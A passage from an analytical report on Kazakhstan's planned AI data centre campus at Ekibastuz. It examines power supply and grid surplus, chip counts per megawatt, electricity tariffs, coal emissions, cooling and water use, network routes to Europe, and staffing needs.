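| 2029 | 162.1 | 144.5 | +17.6 | +2,010 MW |
| 2030 | 173.8 | 150.7 | +23.1 | +2,640 MW |

A site drawing 300 megawatts all year uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, twice the surplus forecast for 2027. The buildings open in stages, so they would use less that year. If the first building ran at full load from July and Firebird's from October, the two would use about 0.66 billion kilowatt-hours, or half the surplus. The published forecasts do not show how much data centre demand they already include.

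For the surplus in 2029, generation would have to grow by 21% in two years, but in the first nine months of 2026 it grew by only 2%. Even to reach the 2026 forecast, generation in the last quarter would have to be about 5% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. In his address of 28 October, President Tokayev called the country's electricity output "catastrophically insufficient" for its plans, which include data centres.

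Even if the forecasts come true, a yearly surplus doesn't guarantee enough power when demand peaks. Consumption in 2025 averaged 14.2 gigawatts but reached a record 17.7 on 18 December, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Targets End to Electricity Deficit by 2027* (2026). A country could have plenty of spare electricity on windy spring nights and still run short on winter evenings.

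Kazakhstan may have little generating capacity to spare this winter. It had 26.8 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025, of which 22.7 was available, according to the *Overview of the electricity and coal market in Kazakhstan* by Samruk-Energy, the state power company that runs both large plants at Ekibastuz. The national grid operator, KEGOC, expects demand to peak at 18.2 gigawatts this winter, which appears to leave 4.5 to spare. But if the available capacity includes most of the country's 3.5 gigawatts of wind, solar and small hydropower, a still, dark evening could leave only about 1 gigawatt, before any breakdowns.

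Kazakhstan's new power plants will help less than their total capacity suggests. The government plans to commission 13.3 gigawatts by the end of 2029, but 5.9 of that is renewable and 0.74 only replaces existing plants, according to the Prime Minister's *Kazakhstan’s Energy System to Reach Power Surplus by 2029*. New factories will need some of the rest.

Other data centres will also need power. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, estimates that existing and planned data centres across Kazakhstan could need 5 gigawatts, Profit.kz reports. Running at that level all year, they would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly twice the surplus forecast for 2030. Mussin argues that new power plants will provide more than 5 gigawatts, but the data centres would leave little of that for other users.

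### Whether Ekibastuz has power to spare

Ekibastuz is well placed because it is in Kazakhstan's northern zone, which generates more electricity than it uses. In 2025 the northern zone generated 88.9 billion kilowatt-hours and used 75.5 billion, while the southern zone generated 16.2 billion and used 30.6 billion. The north sent the south 15.4 billion, about 2 billion more than its own surplus, and net imports from Russia made up the difference. If the Valley had been running in 2025, Kazakhstan would have had to burn more coal, import more electricity from Russia or send less to the south.

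GRES-1, the coal plant that will supply the first building, could probably have generated more electricity in 2025. It has an installed capacity of 4,040 megawatts and generated 24.6 billion kilowatt-hours that year, about 69% of what it would produce at full power all year. At 80%, it would have generated another 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for all three buildings due in 2027. But BAQ.KZ warns that installed capacity doesn't show how much power is spare, because the plant already serves other customers and its output depends on the state of its equipment. Those customers may need all of the plant's output on a winter evening.

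An equipment failure can quickly use up a reserve. At GRES-2, the other large plant nearby, output fell by 13% in 2025 after an equipment failure. The loss was 0.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about 30% of what a 300-megawatt site would use in a year. A third unit is planned there, and The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Says It Will End Russian Electricity Imports by 2027* reports that Kazakhstan has replaced the Russian turbines and generators in the design with Chinese ones.

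Aging equipment is a wider problem. According to the Energy Ministry, wear at the country's combined heat and power plants fell from 64% to 61% after repairs in 2025. The Times of Central Asia cites an estimate of about 76% for the electricity supply infrastructure as a whole, which the government wants to reduce to 45% by 2029.

The main relief at Ekibastuz will come from GRES-3, a 2,640-megawatt coal plant under construction. Orda.kz reports that the plant's units will open gradually between 2029 and 2032. Perhaps only the first units will be running in 2029, so the national target of a full gigawatt by that year is harder to believe than the regional government's schedule for the Valley, which has the later data centres opening between 2029 and 2033.

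In one peak hour in December 2025, the south consumed 4.4 gigawatts, generated only 2.25 and received 1.94 through its link with the north. When the link is full, northern plants can't send any more power south, so a data centre in Ekibastuz can use capacity that would otherwise stand idle. KEGOC is due to finish adding 440 megawatts to the link in 2027, which will help the south but let it compete for more of the same northern power just as the first buildings open.

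The link can also spread disturbances. On 14 August 2026 power failed in parts of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, including some of Almaty. KEGOC traced the disturbance to the shutdown of two generators at Kyrgyzstan's Toktogul hydropower plant, which changed the power flows and overloaded the Kazakh link. Kyrgyzstan accepts that the Toktogul shutdown came first but disputes that it directly caused the outages elsewhere. Ekibastuz is at the safer end of the link, close to the large plants. Zhakyp Khairushev of the national chamber of entrepreneurs still thinks a connection to a single plant is not enough, and also wants the data centres to have backup capacity and a reliable network connection.

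### Whether the chips fit the megawatts

Dividing a site's power by its number of chips gives a figure to compare with what the racks need per chip. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws 132–140 kilowatts (1.8–1.9 per chip), according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*. A rack of the newer Vera Rubin chips draws about 190–230 kilowatts (2.6–3.2 per chip), according to Hashrate Index. These figures exclude building cooling and the network between racks.

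| Announcement | Power available per chip | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ekibastuz: 100,000 GB300 and Vera Rubin chips in 125 MW | 1.25 kW | No |
| Ekibastuz: 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips in 125 MW | 2.8 kW | Yes |
| Armenia, first site: 6,144 B200s in 15 MW | 2.4 kW | Yes, and it is open |
| Armenia, planned second site: 75,000 Vera Rubin chips in 125 MW | 1.7 kW | No |
| Armenia, end of 2027: 70,000 chips in 300 MW | 4.3 kW | Yes, with room to spare |

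Trend reported in July that a $5 billion, 125-megawatt first phase would hold about 100,000 chips. The chips alone would draw more than 125 megawatts, and even the 164 megawatts now listed for the building would not be enough to power the whole facility.

The 45,000 chips in Firebird's export licence fit within the 164 megawatts, even with cooling included. Their 625 racks draw up to 87.5 megawatts, and Epoch AI's allowance for network switches and management machines raises this to about 100. The whole facility would draw 125 megawatts at the power usage effectiveness of 1.25 planned for the Valley, or 140 at Epoch AI's more cautious peak value of 1.4.

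The figure of 100,000 GPUs probably belongs to a later stage. Firebird's press release, quoted by The Times of Central Asia, connects "beyond 100,000" to a three-phase expansion. If the facility held 45,000 GB300s and 55,000 Vera Rubin chips, it would need roughly 330–375 megawatts. That fits the 500 megawatts or so that Firebird plans to have in Kazakhstan after its second phase, according to ServerNews.

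The Next Web's listing for the second Armenian site has the same problem as the July claim. Someone may have counted the two large silicon dies in each Vera Rubin GPU separately. That would mean 37,500 GPUs at 3.3 kilowatts each, which is plausible. A lender should get the number of racks, because racks are harder to double-count.

### How much cheap power matters

Electricity is a small part of an AI cluster's costs and is also small compared with the expected revenue. A load of 125 megawatts running all year uses 1.095 billion kilowatt-hours. The table shows the annual bill at the lowest Ekibastuz rate, at Karakalpakstan's 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and at 8 cents, roughly what industrial customers pay in the United States. It compares each bill with the $1 billion annual cost of a $5 billion first phase written off over five years.

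| Price per kWh | Electricity per year | Share of electricity and write-off combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 cents | $27 million | 2.7% |
| 5 cents | $55 million | 5.2% |
| 8 cents | $88 million | 8.1% |

Including interest, staff and repairs would make these shares even smaller. The $5 billion works out to $40 million a megawatt, which seems realistic because Epoch AI estimates about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at both Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta and Fluidstack Lake Mariner in the United States. It may even be low, since Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project* reports that the company now expects to spend $7–8 billion on a phase with 45,000 chips. At that price, electricity at 2.5 cents would be less than 2% of the total.

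By contrast, when Uzbekistan's government announced the Karakalpakstan tariff, it put electricity at about 70% of the costs of data centres and supercomputer clusters, according to xs.uz's *Investors investing over $100 million in AI infrastructure to receive multiple incentives*. For electricity to make up that share of the costs of Firebird's first phase, it would have to cost more than $2 a kilowatt-hour.

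The Uzbek figure may cover only running costs, not the purchase of the building and chips. Electricity matters much more to a company that owns only the building. Kazakhtelecom's planned $1 billion for infrastructure, written off over 20 years, comes to $50 million a year. If it also paid the $27 million annual electricity bill, electricity would be 35% of the combined cost. A low tariff could therefore determine whether Kazakhtelecom makes money while hardly affecting Firebird.

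A chip owner that pays 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity instead of 8 saves $60 million a year. But if its equipment depreciates by $1 billion a year, each idle day costs about $2.7 million, so a 22-day delay would cancel a full year's saving.

The lowest tariff, 2.5 cents (11.05 tenge by Mussin's conversion), may also be hard to keep. GRES-1 charged an average of 10.49 tenge in 2025, including the payment for keeping capacity available, which leaves only about half a tenge for lines, balancing and future price increases. The plant's average price rose by 14% that year, and the same increase in 2026 would take it to about 12 tenge. Power from GRES-2 already costs 16.25 tenge, or 3.7 cents. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan says the government approved a preferential tariff model in April, but Qazinform describes rates "starting as low as" 2.5 cents, so some investors may pay more.

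Rising coal prices explain some of the pressure. GRES-1 bought 14.8 million tonnes of coal from the nearby Bogatyr mines in 2025, about 0.6 kilograms for every kilowatt-hour it generated. At the mines' average price, that coal cost 2.6 tenge per kilowatt-hour. The price rose 35% in 2025, and Samruk-Energy expects it to rise another 11% in 2026. But even if the price doubled and GRES-1 passed on the whole increase, Firebird's bill would rise by only about $6.4 million a year.

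### Other ways to supply the site

GRES-1 is the only source that can supply the first buildings in 2027. Later buildings have more options.

| Source | When it could supply a large share | Carbon dioxide | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRES-1 | 2027 | Nearly 1 kg per kWh | Existing customers need the power too |
| New coal plant under the 70/30 model | Around 2030 | Somewhat less | No published size, schedule or connection |
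| The operator's own gas plant | After a pipeline arrives | Less than half as much | Fuel supply, probably from Russia |
| Wind with batteries | Two or three years after a decision | Almost none from operation | Calm spells of several days |
| Nuclear | Mid-2030s at the earliest | Almost none from operation | Still at the feasibility stage |

Under the 70/30 model, an investor who builds, expands or modernises a power plant may direct up to 70% of the new capacity to large consumers, and the rest goes to the national grid. To get 300 megawatts, a data centre would need a plant with 429 megawatts of new capacity, and the grid would gain 129. One investor has shown interest in building such a plant in Ekibastuz, but the government has not linked the plant to particular data centres. Orda.kz points out that the published terms for the Valley do not require large tenants to invest in new generation.

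**Gas.** A gas plant can follow changes in load faster than a coal plant, which suits an AI cluster, but supplying the fuel would be difficult. The government signed a memorandum with Russia's Gazprom in October 2025 on a pipeline from Ishim to Astana, but Ekibastuz is not among the cities the government has named as beneficiaries. Running the Valley on this gas would also give Russia a direct way to cut the Valley's fuel supply.

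**Wind and batteries.** Samruk-Energy's 45-megawatt First Wind Power Plant generated about 38% of its theoretical maximum in 2025. At that rate, about 330 megawatts of turbines would generate as much electricity in a year as a constant 125-megawatt load uses. But supplying that load through three days without wind would require 9,000 megawatt-hours of storage, and a battery sized for the evening peak, like those Uzbekistan requires, would run out after a few hours. Wind works better at Ekibastuz if the coal plants remain connected to supply power in calm weather.

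Kazakhstan chose China in 2025 to build two nuclear plants, and specialists are still preparing feasibility studies and project documents. Firebird will probably have replaced its first chips by the time a reactor opens. According to ServerNews, Tokayev has said the country needs to build coal plants without waiting for nuclear ones.

### Emissions and the customers who count them

The Valley's first phase will run largely on coal. If each tonne of Ekibastuz coal releases 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, GRES-1 emits nearly a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, supplying a 125-megawatt load would emit about 1 million tonnes a year, and a gigawatt load about 8.4 million. The coal is also roughly 40% ash, so a gigawatt load would leave about 2 million tonnes of ash a year near the town. New plants can capture much of the sulphur and dust, but they still emit carbon dioxide.

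Relying on coal power from GRES-1 could put off some of the customers Kazakhstan most wants. Amazon, which Tokayev has mentioned as a participant, pledged in 2019 to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. A company with such a target can buy certificates for renewable electricity generated elsewhere, but GRES-1 would still burn the same amount of coal, and critics would notice. Customers without climate targets may not care how the power is generated.

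The operator could buy much of its electricity from cleaner sources at an affordable price. Energia Semirechya, one of Samruk-Energy's wind companies, sold power at 31 tenge (about 7 cents) per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that price, a year's electricity for 125 megawatts would cost $49 million more than at 2.5 cents. The difference is about 5% of the yearly write-off on the first phase. Newer wind farms may charge less. So far, officials have said only that the campus will "explore" renewable energy, according to AzerNEWS's *Kazakhstan develops into regional digital hub* (2026).

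### Who should pay for the grid

Khairushev argues that a large data centre should pay the full cost of its connection, network upgrades, backup capacity and balancing. He thinks households and existing businesses should not pay for any new power station it needs. He recommends the approach Australia is developing, under which large data centres would support new generation, pay their share of connection costs and cut consumption when the grid is under strain. Australia plans to put these rules into law in 2027.

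The risk he describes comes partly from how Kazakhstan sells electricity. Since July 2023, a central company called the Single Buyer has bought power from the plants and resold it at a price that averages cheap and expensive sources. The Astana Times reports that investors in the Valley will have direct delivery options. If GRES-1 sold 300 megawatts directly to the data centres, the Single Buyer might have to replace some of its cheapest power with more expensive power.

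By a rough calculation, if the Single Buyer replaced 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours from GRES-1 with power at GRES-2's price, the extra cost would be about 15 billion tenge a year ($34 million), or 0.12 tenge for every kilowatt-hour the country uses. Few households would notice that increase. At a full gigawatt, the cost would be about 50 billion tenge a year, or 0.4 tenge per kilowatt-hour, which a government would find harder to explain to voters.

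The government replies that residents will not go short of electricity. AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev told reporters in November that the project would develop in line with the country's energy balance and that the government was monitoring the construction of more than 13 gigawatts of new capacity, according to BAQ.KZ. He also wants investors to help pay for social facilities, education and IT centres in the region, but those contributions would not fund grid equipment such as transformers.

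A better argument for the government's position is that a data centre uses power day and night, so it spreads the fixed costs of plants and lines over more sales. If GRES-1 has idle capacity outside the winter peak, selling it at a low price is better for everyone than not selling it. Take-or-pay contracts would also give the plant a steady income, though they don't settle who builds any new lines and power stations. The argument works for the first 300 megawatts during most hours of the year, but not at the winter peak or for a gigawatt, which would require new plants.

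Charging investors more would probably drive away fewer of them than the government may fear, because the extra cost is small relative to the whole project. Kazakhstan's coal programme covers 7.8 gigawatts of new and modernised plants for more than $15.5 billion, or about $2 million a megawatt. Under the 70/30 model, a tenant with a 125-megawatt load would have to pay for about 179 megawatts, or roughly $360 million. An entirely new plant might cost more than the programme's average, but even $500 million would add only 10% to a $5 billion project, and the investor would own a power station that lasts longer than several generations of chips.

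Requiring the three buildings to use less power at peak times would cost even less. If they cut their load by 20% during the 100 hours of the year when supply is tightest, they would free about 60 megawatts for other consumers, and the operators would lose about 0.2% of their annual computing. Training jobs could slow down during those hours while inference continued. The government could write this requirement into the power contracts before the first building opens in 2027.

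## Cooling, water, network links and staff

The first buildings at Ekibastuz will need more than electricity to run at full speed. Almost all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site with 125 megawatts of computing must continuously remove about 125 megawatts of heat. It also needs fibre to its customers and a few hundred people to run it. Kazakhtelecom is responsible for the cooling and the network connection, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*, so Firebird's chips will depend on another company's equipment.

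### How heat leaves a rack

Coolant flows through narrow channels in a metal plate on each chip. Pipes take the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a separate loop of building water. The two liquids never mix, so dirt in the building's pipes can't block the narrow channels in the plates. Pumps then send the building water to equipment outdoors, which releases the heat into the air.

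In a typical rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the coolant removes about 115 of the 132 kilowatts of heat, and fans blow the rest into the hall. Water that warms by 10 degrees must flow at about 2.7 litres a second to carry that 115 kilowatts. The 625 racks that Firebird's licence allows would need a flow of 1.7 cubic metres a second, but the same water recirculates. Their fans would release almost 11 megawatts of heat into the halls, so even a liquid-cooled building needs a large air-conditioning system.

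Liquid cooling leaves little time to react to a fault. If the pumps stopped, 115 kilowatts of heat would warm 100 litres of coolant by about 17 degrees in a minute, and the chips would have to slow down or switch off almost at once. The pumps therefore need batteries as well as generators.

The choice of outdoor equipment determines how much water the site uses. These are rough engineering values for a large site:

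| Equipment | How it works | Water per kWh of heat | Electricity, as a share of the computing load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air over a large radiator | Almost none | 2–5% |
| Chiller | A compressor cools the water, as in a refrigerator | Almost none if air-cooled | 15–25% while it runs |
| Evaporative tower | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | 1.5–2 litres | 3–6% |

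A dry cooler can't make water colder than the outside air, and usually delivers it 5–10 degrees warmer. So an operator in a hot place must choose between running chillers, which use electricity, and evaporating water. Most large companies mix the methods and use water only on hot days. Microsoft reported average water use of 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour for its 2024 financial year, and Amazon reported 0.15 litres for 2024.

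Newer chips make the choice easier because they can be cooled with warmer water. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks can be cooled with water at 45°C. For the Blackwell racks covered by Firebird's licence, the highest safe water temperature depends on the server maker and the flow rate, and many operators keep the water cooler than that.

### Cold winters, hot afternoons and coal dust

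The Ekibastuz design suits the climate. Zakon.kz describes a closed liquid loop for the densest equipment, heat exchangers, and outdoor dry coolers. Temperatures average about −15°C in January and 21°C in July, so dry coolers can provide nearly all the cooling for most of the year.

Cooling is hardest during a few weeks in summer. On a 35°C afternoon, a dry cooler would deliver water at 40–45°C, which Vera Rubin racks could use but some Blackwell racks might not be able to. If Firebird's racks require water at 35°C or below, dry coolers alone won't be enough for several hundred hours a year. The operator could install chillers that stand idle the rest of the time, spray water on the dry coolers, or slow the chips down. Slowing them by 20% for 300 hours would reduce the year's computing by about 0.7%. That may be cheaper than buying chillers for the whole load, but customers would have to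 agree to it.

NVIDIA reports that the cooling system Vertiv supplied for Firebird's site at Hrazdan in Armenia combines chilled water with a type of cooler that releases heat efficiently, and that a central controller adjusts both as the computing load changes. Firebird knows this equipment, so it may want something similar in Kazakhstan.

Winter temperatures at Ekibastuz can fall to −40°C, so the outdoor loop needs a mixture that is more than half antifreeze. This mixture is thicker than water and carries less heat, so the pumps and radiators have to be larger. If the computers stop during a cold spell, they no longer heat the pipes, and the operator must keep the liquid moving and protect any pipes that contain plain water.

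Dust from the open-pit coal mines and the power stations' ash dumps will collect between the fins of the dry coolers and block the air. The fans then use more power and the water comes back warmer, especially on hot days. Regular washing and spare coolers solve most of this. Sulphur gases from burning coal are harder to notice because they corrode the copper and silver contacts in servers slowly. An operator can hang small metal strips in the halls for a month and measure the corrosion before the chips arrive.

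Pre-commissioning work on the first building should end by May 2027, before the summer heat, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to commission first facility of Data Center Valley by June 2027*. Engineers can use electric heaters to simulate the servers' heat, but they can't test the cooling in 38°C outdoor air in spring. The first test in summer conditions will probably come when customers are already using the servers.

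Zakon.kz also reports that the developers are considering ways to reuse the heat, depending on studies of its temperature and cost. Without heat pumps, water at 45–55°C is too cool for a Soviet-style district heating network in midwinter, and the city already gets cheap heat from coal. Greenhouses next to the site would be easier to supply.

### Water for 125 megawatts

A computing load of 125 megawatts running all year produces 1.095 billion kilowatt-hours of heat. The estimate below compares water use with dry cooling and with cooling towers. The dry-cooling figure assumes 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour for topping up the pipes, washing equipment, humidifying winter air and supplying staff. The tower figure assumes that 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour evaporate and that the operator drains another 0.5 litres to stop minerals from building up.

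| | Dry coolers with some chillers | Evaporative towers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water per year | 22,000 m³ | 2.19 million m³ |
| Electricity for cooling, as a share of computing | 8% | 5% |
| Electricity for cooling per year | 88 million kWh | 55 million kWh |
| Cost of that electricity at 2.5 cents | $2.2 million | $1.4 million |

The cooling towers would use as much water as about 40,000 people at 150 litres a day each. Dry cooling would avoid almost all of that for about $800,000 a year in extra electricity, or 38 cents per cubic metre saved. Spraying the dry coolers during the hottest 500 hours would take up to 94,000 cubic metres more water, still a small fraction of what the towers would use.

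Kazakhstan's water ministry estimates that the campus will need 2,300 cubic metres of water a day, or 839,500 a year, at design capacity, according to BAQ.KZ's *Мегапроект «Долина ЦОДов» в Экибастузе потребует 840 тыс. кубометров воды в год*. The water would come from the Satpayev canal, which runs from the Irtysh river past Ekibastuz to Karaganda. The supply would cover drinking water and firefighting as well as the data centres' technical needs.

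The ministry does not specify how many megawatts "design capacity" means. For a full gigawatt running all year, water use comes to 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is consistent with dry coolers, some spraying and a safety margin. For the 215 megawatts of the first phase, it would be 0.45 litres, far too much for a dry design. The annual figure is exactly 365 times the daily one, so if 2,300 cubic metres is the need on a hot summer day, actual annual use will be lower.

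The canal can probably supply this. The ministry considers the amount a negligible share of the canal's flow and expects no shortage from low water in the Irtysh or from growing withdrawals upstream. The developers need to build an intake, but not a new reservoir or a wider canal. When the ministry replied, the project had a technical permit to connect, but the developers had not yet applied for a water allocation, so it had no right to a particular volume.

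The power stations will use far more water than the data centres, and the ministry counts that water separately. American coal plants with cooling ponds typically lose about two litres to evaporation for every kilowatt-hour they generate. If the plants at Ekibastuz lose water at the same rate, supplying a gigawatt all year would use about 17.5 million cubic metres, roughly 20 times the figure for the campus itself. Anyone assessing a developer's promise of a "waterless" data centre there should also ask how much water is used to generate its electricity.

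Karakalpakstan, in north-western Uzbekistan, is much less suited to evaporative cooling. It lies at the downstream end of the Amu Darya, next to the dry bed of the Aral Sea, and Afghanistan is building a large canal upstream. Its capital, Nukus, averages about 28°C in July, and afternoon temperatures often exceed 35°C, so a dry-cooled site would run its chillers much longer than one at Ekibastuz. Salt dust from the old seabed would also corrode the coolers.

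Prices in Uzbekistan encourage investors to build cooling towers when dry cooling would be the better choice. Investors can buy water for 8–12 US cents a cubic metre and electricity for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. If dry cooling took extra power equal to 8% of the computing load, a 125-megawatt site would spend about $4.4 million a year more on electricity than one with towers, and would save at most $260,000 on water. But the extra electricity would cost less than half a percent of the $1 billion in value that such a site's equipment loses each year. Uzbekistan could therefore require dry cooling without driving serious investors away.

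### What different workloads need from the network

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel, which engineers usually measure as a round trip. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second. An operator can increase bandwidth by leasing more capacity, but cannot reduce latency below the minimum set by the distance to the customer.

| Workload | Round trip it tolerates | Fit at Ekibastuz for European users |
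| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight processing of documents or images | Seconds or more | Good |
| Training on data stored at the site | Seconds | Good |
| Chatbots and coding assistants | A few hundred milliseconds | Good |
| Spoken conversation with an AI | About 150 ms | Usable, with little room for detours |
| Cloud gaming | 80 ms, preferably under 40 | Poor |
| Controlling vehicles or robots | Around 10 ms | Unsuitable |

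Network delay can add up for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling on other software. If an agent at Ekibastuz queries a database in Frankfurt 200 times in a row, an 80-millisecond round trip adds 16 seconds to the job. A customer can avoid this delay by keeping a copy of the database near the chips.

Boosteroid, which has a preliminary agreement for the second phase, provides cloud gaming. Nvidia's game-streaming service requires a network round trip of less than 80 milliseconds and recommends less than 40. A site at Ekibastuz could offer that to players in Kazakhstan and parts of Siberia but not in Western Europe. Boosteroid may want the site for AI work instead.

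Sending text takes little bandwidth. If each of Firebird's 45,000 chips produced 5,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about five bytes each, the text would total 9 gigabits a second, or perhaps a few hundred with the extra data that streaming adds to each token. Training requires large transfers at the start, and a petabyte of data takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Companies that train on video may have many petabytes and could send the first load on disks.

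### Routes through Russia, China and the Caspian

The Astana Times reports that the AI ministry puts the Valley's network latency at 80–88 milliseconds, compared with 120–150 on typical routes from Central Asia to Frankfurt or Hong Kong. Profit.kz's *Экибастуз станет точкой притяжения для мировых BigTech-гигантов* (2026) reports that the government has promised to cut latency from 80 to 57 milliseconds, which it considers comparable with Europe's main internet exchanges. Neither article gives the city at the other end of the route.

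Round-trip times can be checked against distance. Ekibastuz is about 4,500 kilometres from Frankfurt in a straight line, and light travels 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 45 milliseconds. Real cables are longer because they follow roads, railways and borders. An 80-millisecond round trip allows a path of up to 8,000 kilometres each way, which is believable for a good route through Russia. A 57-millisecond round trip allows at most 5,700 kilometres, only about a quarter more than the straight line.

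| Route from Ekibastuz to Frankfurt | Approximate minimum length | Shortest possible round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through Russia | 4,500 km | 45 ms |
| Caspian, Azerbaijan, Georgia and the Black Sea | 5,900 km | 59 ms |
| Through China, then by sea past Singapore and Suez | 20,000 km | 200 ms |

The table assumes straight cables between the main points, so the Caspian route would probably take 70–80 milliseconds in practice. That route can't meet the 57-millisecond target for Frankfurt. The target must therefore refer to a nearer city or depend on cables through Russia, whose networks many customers most want to avoid.

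The Chinese route is useful mainly for customers in East Asia and would be an emergency backup at best for Europe. Hong Kong is about as far from Ekibastuz as Frankfurt is, but traffic would pass through networks under Chinese control.

The presidents of Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan put the Caspian cable into operation on 15 October 2026, Interfax reports. It runs for about 380 kilometres between Aktau and Sumqayit and can carry more than 400 terabits a second, about a thousand times what Firebird's chatbots could need. Kazakhtelecom and AzerTelecom own it equally. JAMnews' *First digital bridge beneath Caspian Sea* (2026), written before the launch, gave the cost as around $50 million and forecast commercial service by the end of the year.

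The cable crosses only the Caspian Sea, so a working route to Europe also needs fibre across Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia, a path through Turkey or under the Black Sea, and a contract for capacity on each part. JAMnews expects much of the region's traffic to stay on the established routes. Robert Cutler, writing in The Times of Central Asia, considered long-distance fibre the main bottleneck for Kazakhstan as an AI hub and estimated that a full backbone to Europe would cost several hundred million dollars. On that estimate, the Caspian crossing was a small part of the total cost. Qazinform's *Tokayev, Aliyev launch Trans-Caspian Fiber-Optic Line* mentions possible connections to cables in the Black Sea and the Mediterranean but no contract for them.

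Valery Markin, deputy head of the data centre company Kazteleport, argues that Kazakhstan's main challenge is now telecoms more than buildings. He says a customer like Amazon would want several independent routes and control over which countries its traffic crosses. Bagdat Mussin, Kazakhtelecom's chairman, has called international connections even more important than cheap power.

A second route helps only if it shares nothing with the first, because an excavator can cut two cables that leave Ekibastuz in the same trench. The part inside Kazakhstan is also long, since Aktau is about 2,000 kilometres from Ekibastuz. In August, Qazinform described the site's telecoms as still at the planning stage. A tenant should ask for a map of both routes, then a test in which Kazakhtelecom switches off the Russian one for a day.

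### Whether Ekibastuz can serve Europe

In Astana on 23 October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that Kazakhstan would become "an AI factory hub for all of Europe", according to Cyprus Mail's *NVIDIA chief backs Kazakhstan’s ambition to export AI computing* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in such a hub because it sells the chips, but the idea is technically sound for chatbots and other common uses that tolerate the network delay between Kazakhstan and Europe.

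The "all of Europe" claim is much harder to defend. Huang told a Kazakh television channel that he had in mind a five-gigawatt site with $250 billion of investment, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan’s AI ambitions draw global media attention*. The published plan for the Valley is one gigawatt, and the buildings due in 2027 total 304 megawatts. A European company would also want a full alternative to the Russian route before moving an important service there.

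The site best suits work that can wait: processing documents in bulk, generating training data, and training or adapting models whose owners accept storing them there. Chatbots and coding assistants are a good next step if another site can take over when the link fails. A sensible European customer would start with overflow work and keep its most urgent requests at a nearer site. The operator could then show a year of latency and outage records to more hesitant customers.

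### How many people the site needs

A data centre employs most of its people during construction. The American figures below come from the companies' own announcements in 2024 and 2025, and companies seeking local approval have a reason to overstate job numbers.

| Site | Planned power | Builders at the peak | Permanent jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | 1,800 | 100 |
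| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2 GW or more | 5,000 | 500 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Not announced | 3,000 | 500, later about 800 |
| Data Center Valley, Ekibastuz | 1 GW | More than 300 so far | 500 |

The figure of 500 jobs at Ekibastuz comes from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov inspected the implementation of the President’s instructions*, which describes the jobs as highly skilled work in energy, computing, AI and related fields. Five hundred is a reasonable number for a gigawatt by American standards. But officials now expect just over 250 permanent jobs from the new facilities, so the larger figure probably covers the whole campus.

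A rough calculation supports the estimate of 250. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays, illness and training. If each building always needs three electricians, three cooling technicians, four server and network technicians, four guards and a shift manager, it has 15 posts and needs 75 people. Three buildings would need 225, and perhaps 40 daytime managers, planners and specialists would bring the total to 265. Ten buildings staffed the same way would need about 790, so the estimate of 500 assumes that the buildings share guards and control rooms.

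Zakon.kz reported more than 300 construction workers and 60 machines on the site in mid-2026, with equipment installation due from January to June 2027. The workforce will have to grow several times over for three buildings to open next year. The schedule has probably slipped already. In August the plan was to finish the first centre's main buildings by the end of 2026, but in November Trend reported that work there had only reached the foundations. Builders can pour concrete in an Ekibastuz winter, but they have to heat it, which slows the work and makes it more expensive.

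**Electrical and cooling technicians** keep the building running. Ekibastuz is unusually strong in the electrical trades because of its power stations. The data centres will compete for those workers with the existing plants and with GRES-3, a coal plant under construction. The city would gain little if better pay at the data centres left a power station short of experienced staff. Cooling technicians are rarer, because few people in Kazakhstan have worked on liquid-cooled racks.

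**Network and cluster engineers** find faults and keep thousands of chips working together. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 45,000 would have about 21 interruptions a day. Software can move the work to spare machines, but someone on site still has to replace the failed part.

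**Security staff** guard the gates and halls, check visitors and watch the cameras. They are the easiest group to hire locally, although the export licence may require more thorough vetting than a guard would normally expect.

### Hiring in a small industrial city

Kazakhstan has few experienced operators to recruit. Its commercial data centres have about 40 megawatts and 4,000 racks in total, according to Profit.kz's *DCC Kazakhstan*. The three buildings at Ekibastuz would have more than seven times that power. The existing racks average about 10 kilowatts each, so most of the country's technicians have trained on air-cooled equipment. Kazakhtelecom's Almaty supercomputer is a better place to train, but it was running at full load in April, as Mussin told the government, and Kazakhtelecom can't easily spare the staff who run it.

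The closest training scheme is at Toraighyrov University in Pavlodar, about 120 kilometres from the site. BAQ.KZ reports that the university has signed a memorandum with KT-Telecom on internships and practical teaching, and an agreement with Universiti Putra Malaysia. Third- and fourth-year students would take short courses in running data centres, while new students could study for a double degree. The short courses could produce junior technicians for 2027. Students who start a four-year degree now will graduate around 2030, after the campus is supposed to have reached a gigawatt.

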